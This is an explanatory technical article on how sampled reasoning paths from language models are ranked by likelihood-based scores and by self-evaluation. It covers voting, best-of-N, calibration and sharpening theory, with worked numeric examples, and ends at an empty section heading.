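# Ranking Sampled Reasoning Paths by Model Likelihood or by Self-Evaluation

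## Sampling several solutions and choosing one

A language model given the same hard problem several times will usually write different solutions, often with different answers. A system that must return one answer then needs a rule for choosing it. Many rules start by scoring each solution, and two kinds of score require only language models. A likelihood score is the probability that a model assigns to the solution's text. A self-evaluation score comes from asking the model whether its own solution is right. Researchers use both to choose answers and to decide which solutions to train another model on.

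### How one model writes different solutions

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far and computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, then

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

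The sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws a marker that ends the output.

Temperature and truncation change the probabilities from which a model samples each token. Temperature divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. With two candidate tokens at 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 moves them to about 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature above 1 brings them closer together. Truncation removes unlikely tokens, for instance by keeping only the 40 most likely. As Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, the solutions therefore come from a distribution that can differ from the model's raw probabilities. Anyone defining a score from token probabilities has to specify which distribution it uses.

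A language model that always chose the most likely token would write the same solution every time. When tokens are sampled randomly, a different word early on can change the rest of the solution. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a word problem about a woman who sells eggs. Two of the three sampled solutions reach the correct answer, 18 dollars, by different steps, while the third contains a mistake and gives a different answer. Each such solution, including its written steps and final answer, is called a reasoning path.

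In programming and formal proof, a machine can often test every path by running the code or checking the proof line by line, but ordinary maths questions have no such check. Benchmarks have answer keys, but a fair test of a selection rule uses the key only to mark the answer after the rule has picked it.

### Rules for choosing

Best-of-N takes $N$ paths, keeps the one with the highest score and returns its answer. A majority vote needs no scores and returns the answer that the most paths reach. Wang and colleagues named this procedure self-consistency. They hypothesized that correct reasoning paths, even when they differ, tend to reach the same final answer more often than faulty ones do. Hariri and colleagues prefer the word "plurality" because the winning answer may have fewer than half the votes, but "majority vote" is the usual name.

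A weighted vote adds up the scores of the paths behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. If path $i$ has answer $a_i$ and score $s_i$, the winner is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} s_i$$

Filtering drops the lowest-scoring paths and then holds a vote among the rest.

These rules can give different answers. Suppose two paths to the egg problem end in 18, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three end in 26, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The majority vote returns 26. Best-of-N returns 18, and so does the weighted vote, by 1.5 to 1.2. Filtering down to the best three paths leaves two votes for 18 and one for 26. Adding 0.5 to every score keeps the paths in the same order, so best-of-N and filtering still return 18. But the weighted vote now returns 26, by 2.7 to 2.5, because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

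Scores from different methods have very different scales, so Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, rescale them before voting. They apply a softmax to the scores of all the paths for one question, using a temperature that is separate from the sampling temperature and tuned on held-out questions. At a very high temperature, all the weights become equal, giving a plain majority vote. Near zero, the highest-scoring path gets all the weight, which is best-of-N.

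Best-of-N selects the path with the highest score, so one wrong path with a mistakenly high score can spoil the result, and the chance of sampling such a path grows with $N$. Voting is less affected by one bad score, but it can fail when the model makes the same mistake in many paths.

### The ceiling, and where voting stalls

A selection rule can pick a correct path only if the sample contains one, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems with at least one correct path. Papers call this share coverage, or pass@k, where k is the number of samples. If each path to a problem is correct with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ is correct is $1-(1-s)^n$. For example, if $s = 0.05$, fifty samples will include a correct path about 92% of the time.

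In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far selection falls short of always picking a correct sample when one exists. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on competition mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They selected answers by majority voting and with reward models, which are separate models trained to score solutions. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems solved.

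Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain that the stall occurs because the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer as samples accumulate. If that answer is wrong, further sampling only makes the wrong result more certain. They examined 256 paths from a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for each of 500 competition problems. At least one path was correct on 88% of the problems, but the vote was correct on only 45%, and it had nearly stopped improving by 64 samples.

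The same data also show an advantage of voting. Voting solved 45% of the problems, although the model answered only 20% of them correctly in more than half of its attempts. On the other 25%, the correct answer led with a minority of the votes because the wrong attempts were split among different answers.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the distance between ceiling and selection the generation-verification gap, which is its usual name. The gap limits how much a score could improve on counting. Its size should be interpreted carefully because a path counts as correct whenever its final answer is correct, even if that answer was a guess. Ten blind guesses on a four-choice question include the right option 94% of the time, so a high ceiling on a multiple-choice test shows little about reasoning.

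A score can close some of the gap only by changing the chosen answer when the most frequent one is wrong. With unlimited samples, a weighted vote returns the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. If a wrong answer appears in 45% of the paths and the correct one in 30%, the correct one wins only when its paths score, on average, more than one and a half times as high. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that if a scorer gives correct solutions higher scores on average, weighted voting approaches a higher accuracy than plain voting as the number of samples grows. That result concerns accuracy over a whole benchmark, and a slight advantage for correct paths can still leave the answers to many individual questions unchanged.

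### How many samples a good score could save

A score can also be useful when a plain vote would pick the right answer given enough samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues consider a model that is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The number of correct paths $X$ among $n$ follows a binomial distribution. A plain vote succeeds when $X > n/2$, with ties broken by a coin toss, and needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time.

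If every correct path has twice the weight of an incorrect one, the vote succeeds when $2X > n - X$, that is, when more than a third of the paths are correct. Fewer than 10 samples are then enough to succeed 90% of the time. With nine paths, for example, the plain vote needs five correct ones and gets them 73% of the time. The weighted vote needs only four, which outweigh the five incorrect paths 8 to 5, and it succeeds 90% of the time.

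The doubled weights in this example come from a hypothetical oracle that recognises every correct path. A real score will give some wrong paths more weight than right ones, so the saving only illustrates what is possible. The two-answer setting is the worst case for a plain vote, because all the wrong paths give the same answer. With many possible answers, one that appears in only 20% of the paths can win if the other 80% all give different answers.

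### Comparing paths to one question

Every rule above compares paths for the same question. Much of the research on model confidence instead examines whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones across a set of questions, which is what a user needs when deciding which answers to double-check. A score can be able to rank paths within a question without being able to separate right answers from wrong ones across questions, and vice versa.

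The usual measure across questions is calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. To compute the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 70% of the time, their bin has a gap of 0.1.

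A second common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

Taubenfeld and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how little these measures can reveal about whether a confidence score helps choose between answers to the same question. In it, a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. The confidence score is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. This score is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for all the paths sampled for any one question, so best-of-N has no basis for choosing among them and a weighted vote gives the same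 result as an unweighted one.

AUROC does not reveal the problem if it compares correct and incorrect answers from across the whole set. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, this score has an AUROC of 0.95, because most correct answers belong to easy questions and most incorrect ones to hard questions. Within any single question, its AUROC is 0.5. An AUROC is therefore of little use to someone choosing among paths unless it is clear which pairs of answers were compared.

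Conversely, a score can be badly calibrated and still choose perfectly. If a model is often wrong, a score that gave 0.99 to every correct path and 0.98 to every incorrect one would greatly overstate the chance that the incorrect paths are right, but it would still rank every correct path above them.

Taubenfeld and colleagues propose a measure suited to this task, called within-question discrimination. It pairs each correct path with each incorrect path to the same question and gives the fraction of pairs in which the correct path scores higher. Random ordering gives 50%. Questions whose paths are all correct or all incorrect contribute no pairs, and evenly split questions contribute the most. For example, 30 paths split 15 to 15 give 225 pairs, but a 29 to 1 split gives only 29. The measure therefore mostly describes questions of middling difficulty for the model.

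### The models and tests behind the evidence

Researchers can also use scores to select training material. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually larger. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-35B answer almost 6,000 research-level maths questions, then trained Qwen3.5-2B, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters, on the responses. The student gained 2.8 percentage points on one test of research mathematics and wrote much shorter solutions. A teacher can write many paths for each question, so here too someone has to choose which to keep. The teacher and the student may assign very different probabilities to the same path.

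Most experiments on choosing paths draw on a few sets of questions with answers that a program can mark:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems.
- MATH consists of harder competition problems; many papers use a subset of 500, called MATH-500.
- GPQA has four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts can answer and most other people cannot, even with the web. Papers generally use its "Diamond" subset.
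- AIME is an American high-school contest with 30 problems a year across two papers, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.
- HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is a contest for advanced high-school students.

Leading models have largely solved these benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues report 97% for GPT-5.5 on both AIME and HMMT, and conclude that the two contests are now mainly useful for evaluating smaller models and trying out new methods. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a historical baseline. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out in November 2023; by April 2026, CodeSOTA's leaderboard of reasoning benchmarks listed several models above 90% on it.

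A selection rule makes no difference when every path is right, so experiments on these tests need models that still make mistakes. They often also need token probabilities and the full text of the reasoning, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that providers of closed models do not consistently release reasoning traces. For both reasons, researchers tend to use smaller models with downloadable weights. The nine that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested, for instance, range from 2 to 123 billion parameters. Their results carry over to today's leading models only if a score that ranks a small model's paths on school and contest problems also works on the much harder problems that a leading model gets wrong.

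## How each score is computed

Different scores can produce different winners from the same small sample. Suppose a model has written five paths for the egg problem, whose correct answer is 18. The numbers below are invented, and all logarithms are natural.

| Path | Answer | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Mean log-probability | Response probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 40 | −8.0 | −0.20 | 0.819 | 0.90 |
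| B | 18 | 100 | −15.0 | −0.15 | 0.861 | 0.80 |
| C | 26 | 25 | −6.0 | −0.24 | 0.787 | 0.40 |
| D | 26 | 30 | −6.6 | −0.22 | 0.803 | 0.35 |
| E | 26 | 50 | −10.5 | −0.21 | 0.811 | 0.30 |

Best-of-N returns path C, which is wrong, if it ranks paths by summed log-probability. It returns a correct path if it ranks them by mean log-probability (path B) or by P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being correct (path A).

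### Summed and mean log-probability

The probability of a whole path is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the question and the text so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a question $x$ and a path $z$ with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$,

$$\log p(z \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})$$

where $z_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. Path C's sum of −6 means that the model would write exactly that text about once in 400 attempts. For path B the figure is about once in 3.3 million.

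Most of that difference comes from length. No token has a log-probability above 0, so each added token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. This favors paths that leave out reasoning steps. A bare guess of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, would score −4.6 and rank above every path in the table.

Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability, and its exponential is the response probability:

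$$\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\right]^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\right)$$

Many papers report perplexity, which is the reciprocal of this number. All three measures give the same ranking of paths, with lower perplexity being better.

Averaging removes the length penalty, but it favors predictable text. A token raises the mean whenever its log-probability is above the mean so far, and repeated text is especially easy to predict. Suppose path A went on to restate 60 tokens of its own working, each with a probability of 0.99. Its sum would fall only from −8 to −8.6, but its mean would rise from −0.2 to −0.086, which would place it above B even though the added tokens contain no new reasoning.

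In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) examined 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fairly hard MATH problems and found that perplexity gave disproportionately good scores to responses that contained no answer. Text that loops without reaching a conclusion would produce this pattern.

Both scores take almost no extra computation when they come from the generator, which already computes the probabilities while sampling. The program only has to save them. It should save the raw probabilities, because truncation raises those of the tokens it keeps by an amount that varies from one position to the next. Another model can also score a finished path by processing the question and the path in one pass. This is much faster than generating the path, because the model processes all the positions in parallel.

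### A separate term for the answer

The final answer may take up one or two tokens in a path of several hundred, so it hardly affects the sum or the mean. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, give it a term of its own. Their score for reasoning $r$ and answer $y$ is

$$\text{score}(r, y) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid r, x)$$

This is the log of the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer, by the chain rule of probability. The second term is hard to measure directly because the model could continue the text in many ways unrelated to which answer it would most likely give. Leang and colleagues therefore append an instruction to output the final answer and measure the probability of $y$ after that instruction. They take $y$ from the reasoning text, so the term measures how likely the model is to restate an answer the path has already reached. Computing this term takes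 one short extra pass per path. A path without an answer gets −10 for this term.

The reasoning term is a sum, so length still matters a lot. Path A's reasoning term is 2 points lower than path C's, so A ranks above C only if its answer term is more than 2 points higher. That requires the model to give C's answer less than 14% of the probability it gives A's. A variant called PiCSAR-N uses an average for the reasoning term instead. In the five-path example, those averages differ by less than 0.1, so the answer term would usually determine the ranking.

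### Entropy and self-certainty

Log-probability uses only the probability of the token that the sampler drew. Other scores use the whole next-token distribution and measure how concentrated it is. The best-known measure is entropy,

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_i(j) \log p_i(j)$$

where $p_i(j)$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Averaging $-H_i$ over the path gives a score for which higher means more certain.

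Kang and colleagues propose self-certainty, which measures how far each distribution is from the uniform one:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V \cdot p_i(j)\big)$$

Dividing the inner sum by $-V$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

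Entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens barely count. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Since nearly all of them are implausible at any given position, the score depends mainly on how low the model sets their probabilities.

Entropy and self-certainty can rank positions differently. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 at one position and 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001 at another. Entropy is 0.40 at the first position and 0.71 at the second, so by entropy the model is more certain at the first, where one token is much more likely than the rest. Self-certainty is 1.27 at the first position and 2.42 at the second, so by self-certainty the model is more certain at the second, where two tokens are equally likely.

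Self-certainty adds almost no computation, since the model produces these distributions anyway. But computing it requires access to all $V$ probabilities at every position, taken before any truncation, because truncation sets some probabilities to zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Like any average over tokens, self-certainty can also rise when a path contains a lot of predictable text.

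### Confidence in parts of a long path

A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens, and an average over all of them can hide one bad stretch. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, address this with a method called DeepConf, which scores parts of a path. It starts with a confidence value for each position, computed from the $k$ most likely tokens only:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_i(j)$$

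The value is high when the runners-up have very low probabilities, so the minus sign is correct. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8. With $k = 1$ the order would flip, because only the highest probability would count, and a lower one would give a higher score.

Averaging $C_i$ over the path gives an overall confidence close in spirit to self-certainty. DeepConf also averages it over a sliding window of, for example, the previous 2,048 tokens, which gives a group confidence for each window. Fu and colleagues turn these values into several scores for a path:

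- Bottom-10% confidence is the average over the tenth of the windows with the lowest group confidence.
- Lowest group confidence is the value for the single worst window.
- Tail confidence ignores the windows and averages $C_i$ over the last 2,048 tokens or so.

They chose low windows because they had seen that runs of low-confidence tokens such as "wait" and "however" often came before errors. They chose the tail because reasoning often gets worse near the end of a long path, where the conclusion is.

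A path of 20,000 tokens might have a confidence of 15 everywhere except for a stretch of 2,048 tokens in the middle, where it is 8. Its overall average would be 14.3, close to the 15 it would have without the weak stretch. Its lowest group confidence would be 8, its bottom-10% confidence about 9.7 and its tail confidence 15. For paths as short as A to E, the last 2,048 tokens are the whole path, so tail confidence equals the overall average.

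Computing these scores requires only the top few probabilities at each position. Lowest group confidence can also save computation, since a program can stop generating a path as soon as one window's confidence falls below a threshold. Fu and colleagues set the threshold for each question using 16 complete paths.

### Asking the model for a verdict

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model a question and one of its own answers, labelled as a proposed answer, and ask whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The score is the probability the model assigns to option A as its next output. They often put 20 solved examples before the question, which mainly improves calibration.

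In another version, Kadavath and colleagues show the model five of its own samples before asking it to evaluate one of them. This clearly helped on tasks with short answers but helped less on tasks with long ones, such as GSM8K. It also takes a lot of compute for reasoning paths, because the prompt has to contain several of them.

Taubenfeld and colleagues adapted P(True) to whole reasoning paths. After the finished path they add a sentence in which the model announces that it will rate its confidence in the proposed answer "as either 0 or 1", followed by "Proposed confidence: (". If $e$ is this added text, the score is

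$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"1"} \mid x, z, e)$$

Digits replace the words "True" and "False" because some benchmarks have those words as answers, which could confuse the model. The open bracket leads the model to produce the digit next.

Because the added text comes after the path, the computer can reuse its earlier calculations for the question and the path. It then processes only about 20 more tokens and generates one, whereas a typical path has hundreds of tokens. If a prompt puts instructions before the path, the model has to process the whole path again.

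Verbalised confidence uses the answer the model writes instead of the probability it assigns to that answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues test two versions. The binary version uses the same prompt as P(True) and records the digit the model writes, while the other asks for a rating "on a scale of 0-100". Both work with any model that returns text.

The binary version discards much of the information in P(True). If the program takes the more likely digit, paths A and B get 1, and C, D and E get 0. A vote still returns 18, but best-of-N cannot choose between A and B. If P(True) were above 0.5 for all five paths, every path would get 1 and the weighted vote would be a plain majority vote.

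A related score compares the probabilities of two verdicts. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalReasoning*, ask the model to act as an expert evaluator and judge whether a response has sound steps, a correct conclusion and a clear explanation. The score is

$$\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

The log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" is positive when the model gives "yes" the higher probability. If the two words share all the probability, this difference is a rescaled P(True) and ranks the paths in the same order. A P(True) of 0.90 becomes 2.20, 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.30 becomes −0.85. This correspondence no longer holds when other tokens take some of the probability. If "yes" has 0.09 and "no" has 0.01, the difference is still 2.20, but P(True) is only 0.09.

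### Written checks

Yuan and colleagues prompt the model for a verdict followed by a brief explanation, but the program reads the score at the verdict, before the model has written any explanation, so the verdict cannot benefit from a written check. In self-grading, the model first writes a critique, perhaps redoing the arithmetic, and then gives a yes or no or a mark.

Elsewhere in their work, Yuan and colleagues use a prompt with this order, where the judge comments on a response's final answer, reasoning and completeness before giving a judgement. That prompt is a marking tool, because it includes a reference answer and a different model does the judging. Self-grading also includes a written check, but it has no reference answer, and the generator judges its own path.

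A written verdict depends on which critique the model happens to sample. Sampling $K$ critiques and averaging their verdicts $v_1, \dots, v_K$, with 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", makes the score less random:

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

With one critique, the score can only be 0 or 1, and with four it has five possible values. Generating a critique takes about as much compute as generating any other text of the same length. If each critique is as long as the path it checks, checking ten paths once each takes about as much compute as sampling ten more, so a fair test would compare self-grading on ten paths with a majority vote over twenty.

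### Turning scores into votes

A majority vote on the five paths returns 26 by three votes to two. Weighting each vote by response probability gives 2.40 for 26 and 1.68 for 18, so the answer stays the same. Weighting by P(True) gives 1.05 for 26 and 1.70 for 18, which changes the answer to 18.

Weighting the vote by response probability could not have changed the winner, because the weights are too similar. Suppose the leading answer has $k_1$ paths and a rival has $k_2$. If the largest weight is less than $k_1/k_2$ times the smallest, the leading answer keeps its lead however the weights are distributed. Here $k_1/k_2$ is 1.5, and the largest response probability is 1.09 times the smallest. Taubenfeld and colleagues note that the original self-consistency experiments tried weighting by probability without success, and that this was attributed to the scores being too close together.

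The softmax described earlier can widen these gaps. It gives path $i$, with score $s_i$, the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{w_i}{w_k} = e^{(s_i - s_k)/T}$$

The ratio on the right shows why a very high $T$ gives a majority vote and a $T$ near 0 gives best-of-N. The outcome depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score no longer changes it.

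With response probabilities and $T = 1$, answer 18 gets 41% of the total weight, barely more than its 40% share of the paths. With $T = 0.05$, it gets 61% and is selected. A badly chosen temperature can also cancel the benefit of a useful score. A P(True) vote selects 18 at $T = 1$, with 52% of the weight, but reverts to 26 at $T = 2$.

The right temperature depends on the scale of the score. On a 0–100 scale with $T = 1$, a path rated 5 points higher than another gets about 148 times its weight, so a few paths decide the vote. In experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues with ten paths, accuracy with this setting was 1.4% lower, in relative terms, than with a plain vote. With a tuned temperature, the same ratings made accuracy 0.4% higher than the plain vote.

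Tuning the temperature improved P(True) too. A plain vote needed an average of 14.2 paths to match ten paths weighted by P(True) at $T = 1$, and 18.6 to match ten at the tuned temperature. The researchers chose one temperature for each combination of model and score, using a tenth of the questions. Tuning therefore requires some questions with known answers, although computing the scores does not.

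Summed log-probabilities cause the opposite problem. They cannot be used directly as weights because they are negative, and each additional path would lower its answer's total. A softmax with $T = 1$ turns them into weights proportional to each path's likelihood. Path C then gets 59% of the weight and D gets 32%, while B, the longest, gets less than 0.01%, so the shortest paths largely decide the vote.

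Kang and colleagues avoid the question of scale by using ranks. The path ranked $r$ among $N$ gives its answer $(N - r + 1)^q$ votes, a rule based on the Borda count used in some elections. At $q = 0$ this is a majority vote, and as $q$ grows the top-ranked path dominates. Response probability ranks the paths B, A, E, D, C. With $q = 1$ they contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 18 wins by 9 to 6. Ranks can change the result even when the scores are nearly equal, but they give tiny differences that may be noise the same weight as large ones.

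### When more likely paths are more accurate

Best-of-N with the summed log-probability pushes the output towards likely paths. To study that shift mathematically, it helps to have a version that can be adjusted smoothly. Raising every path's probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling gives the power distribution,

$$p_\alpha(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z \mid x)^\alpha}{Z_\alpha}, \qquad Z_\alpha = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid x)^\alpha$$

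At $\alpha = 1$, the distribution is the original model's. Larger values sharpen it by moving probability towards paths that were already likely, and as $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the most likely path remains. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) gives an exact expression for how the average of any property of the paths changes as $\alpha$ increases.

The property of interest here is correctness. Let $f(z)$ be 1 if path $z$ is correct and 0 otherwise, so that expected accuracy is $A(\alpha) = \sum_z p_\alpha(z \mid x) f(z)$. The derivation starts from

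$$\log p_\alpha(z \mid x) = \alpha \log p(z \mid x) - \log Z_\alpha$$

The derivative of $\log Z_\alpha$ with respect to $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{\sum_z p(z \mid x)^\alpha \log p(z \mid x)}{Z_\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p]$$

which is the average log-probability under the sharpened distribution. Each path's probability therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d p_\alpha(z \mid x)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z \mid x)\big(\log p(z \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p]\big)$$

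A path gains probability if its log-probability is above the current average and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying by $f(z)$ and summing over all paths gives

$$\frac{dA}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_\alpha[f \log p] - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p] = \operatorname{Cov}_\alpha(f, \log p)$$

Sharpening a little raises accuracy if correctness and log-probability have a positive covariance, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. Since $f$ is always 0 or 1, the covariance can be written more concretely:

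$$\operatorname{Cov}_\alpha(f, \log p) = A(1-A)\,(L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $L_{\text{right}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average summed log-probabilities of correct and incorrect paths. For a given gap between them, sharpening has the most effect when the model is right about half the time, and almost none when it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

The identity applies to paths for a single question, so a correlation measured across a whole benchmark does not show whether sharpening will help. It uses the summed log-probability, which penalizes longer paths. If correct paths tend to be longer because they include the working, the covariance can be negative even when their tokens are more predictable. The sign of the covariance has to be measured for each model and task.

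Sharpening can lower accuracy. Suppose a model begins the egg problem by subtracting 60% of the time, then uses one of two equally likely wordings, both of which reach 18. The other 40% of the time, it begins by adding, always continues in the same words and reaches 26. The three paths have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so 18 is the most likely answer, but the most likely path ends in 26. Accuracy is 60% at $\alpha = 1$, 53% at $\alpha = 2$ and 39% at $\alpha = 4$. A majority vote with many samples would return 18 because it adds up the different routes to the same answer.

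Zenn and Geiping show that, in general, lowering the ordinary sampling temperature cannot reproduce the power distribution, because temperature rescales the probabilities at each token separately, without accounting for what can follow. In the example, a token temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of starting with subtraction from 60% to 69%, which also raises accuracy, while sharpening whole paths with the corresponding power, $\alpha = 2$, lowers accuracy to 53%.

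### Log-likelihood as a self-reward

Researchers can also train a model to produce its own high-scoring paths directly, without sampling many and choosing among them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of this training, which they call sharpening, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They start by asking why training a model on its own outputs would help when it cannot add information that the model did not have.

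Some of what a model contains takes a lot of computation to extract. Computing the likelihood of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely of all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Training could do some of this search in advance and store the result in the model's weights.

Their general definition allows any self-reward that comes from the model alone, including a judgement of its own work. The theorems use the simplest choice, the summed log-probability:

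$$r_{\text{self}}(z \mid x) = \log p(z \mid x)$$

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to train on this reward. The more direct one samples $N$ responses to each question and trains the model to imitate the most likely one. This moves the extra computation of best-of-N from inference to training.

The other method uses reinforcement learning. It looks for a new model $\pi$ with a high average reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

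$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log p(z \mid x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward $r$, the best solution is proportional to $p\,e^{r/\beta}$. When the reward is $\log p$, this becomes

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

The result is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$, so the covariance identity applies to it. Other rewards have a similar identity, in which accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and the reward as the penalty weakens and $1/\beta$ grows. If the reward is P(True), for example, accuracy rises when P(True) is higher on average for correct paths than for incorrect paths to the same question.

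In this theory, a model is sharpened if, for almost every question, it puts nearly all its probability on the original model's most likely response. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, will find that response if the model gives it a probability above one half. All the response's prefixes then also have probabilities above one half, so no competing token can be more likely at any step.

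In the three-path example, greedy decoding from the original model starts with subtraction and returns the correct answer, 18. Training with $\beta = 0.5$ gives $\alpha = 3$, which raises the probability of the path ending in 26 to 54%. Greedy decoding now returns 26, which is wrong, even though the training worked as intended. Huang and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that likely responses are good, and their theorems concern how efficiently training can find them.

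That efficiency depends on how often the original model produces its most likely response, $z^*(x)$. They measure this with the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(z^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

The subscript in $C_{\text{cov}}$ stands for coverage, which here concerns the most likely response, whether or not it is correct, and so differs from the coverage that pass@k measures. Any method that learns only by sampling responses and computing their likelihoods needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Training on the most likely of $N$ samples comes close to this limit.

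The coverage requirement can be modest for short answers. If the most likely response has a probability of 0.0025, like path C, it appears about once in 400 samples. But a path of 5,000 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.2 has a summed log-probability of −1,000, so even a very large number of samples would be unlikely to produce it again. Huang and colleagues also analyse a looser goal, in which any response close to the most likely one counts, and this requires much less coverage. They also show that reinforcement learning can avoid the coverage requirement by deliberately exploring new responses, if the set of possible models has enough structure.

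Reinforcement learning works less well when the top responses are nearly tied. If their log-probabilities are −6.00 and −6.01, the rewards differ by only 0.01, and training has to be extremely precise to separate them. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it keeps the higher-scoring response however small the gap.

### What each score needs

Which scores are practical often depends on what the model's programming interface returns. Some interfaces return only text, which allows only verbalised confidence and self-grading. Others also return the probabilities of the top few tokens, which is enough for DeepConf and usually for P(True), but not for self-certainty.

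A teacher or student model can score a path with its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, even if the generator uses a different one. However, mean log-probabilities per token are not directly comparable across tokenisers. If two models both give a text a summed log-probability of −8, but one splits it into 40 tokens and the other into 50, the means are −0.20 and −0.16. A method that compares two models' probabilities token by token needs both models to share a tokeniser.

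| Score | Token probabilities | Extra call | Second model | Shared tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed or mean log-probability from the generator | Sampled tokens | No | No | No |
| PiCSAR's joint score | Sampled tokens and restated answer | Short pass over the answer | No | No |
| Entropy or self-certainty | Whole vocabulary at every position | No | No | No |
| DeepConf's confidence scores | Top $k$ tokens at every position | No | No | No |
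| P(True) | Verdict token | About 20 tokens read, one written | No | No |
| Log p(yes) minus log p(no) | Both verdict tokens | Evaluation prompt and path read again | No | No |
| Verbalised confidence | None | About 20 tokens read, a digit or number written | No | No |
| Self-grading | None | A written check for each path | No | No |
| Log-probability from a teacher or student | Path tokens, from the second model | One reading pass | Yes | No |
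| Token-by-token comparison of two models | Path tokens, from both models | One reading pass | Yes | Yes |

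## Voting and best-of-N tests on short solutions

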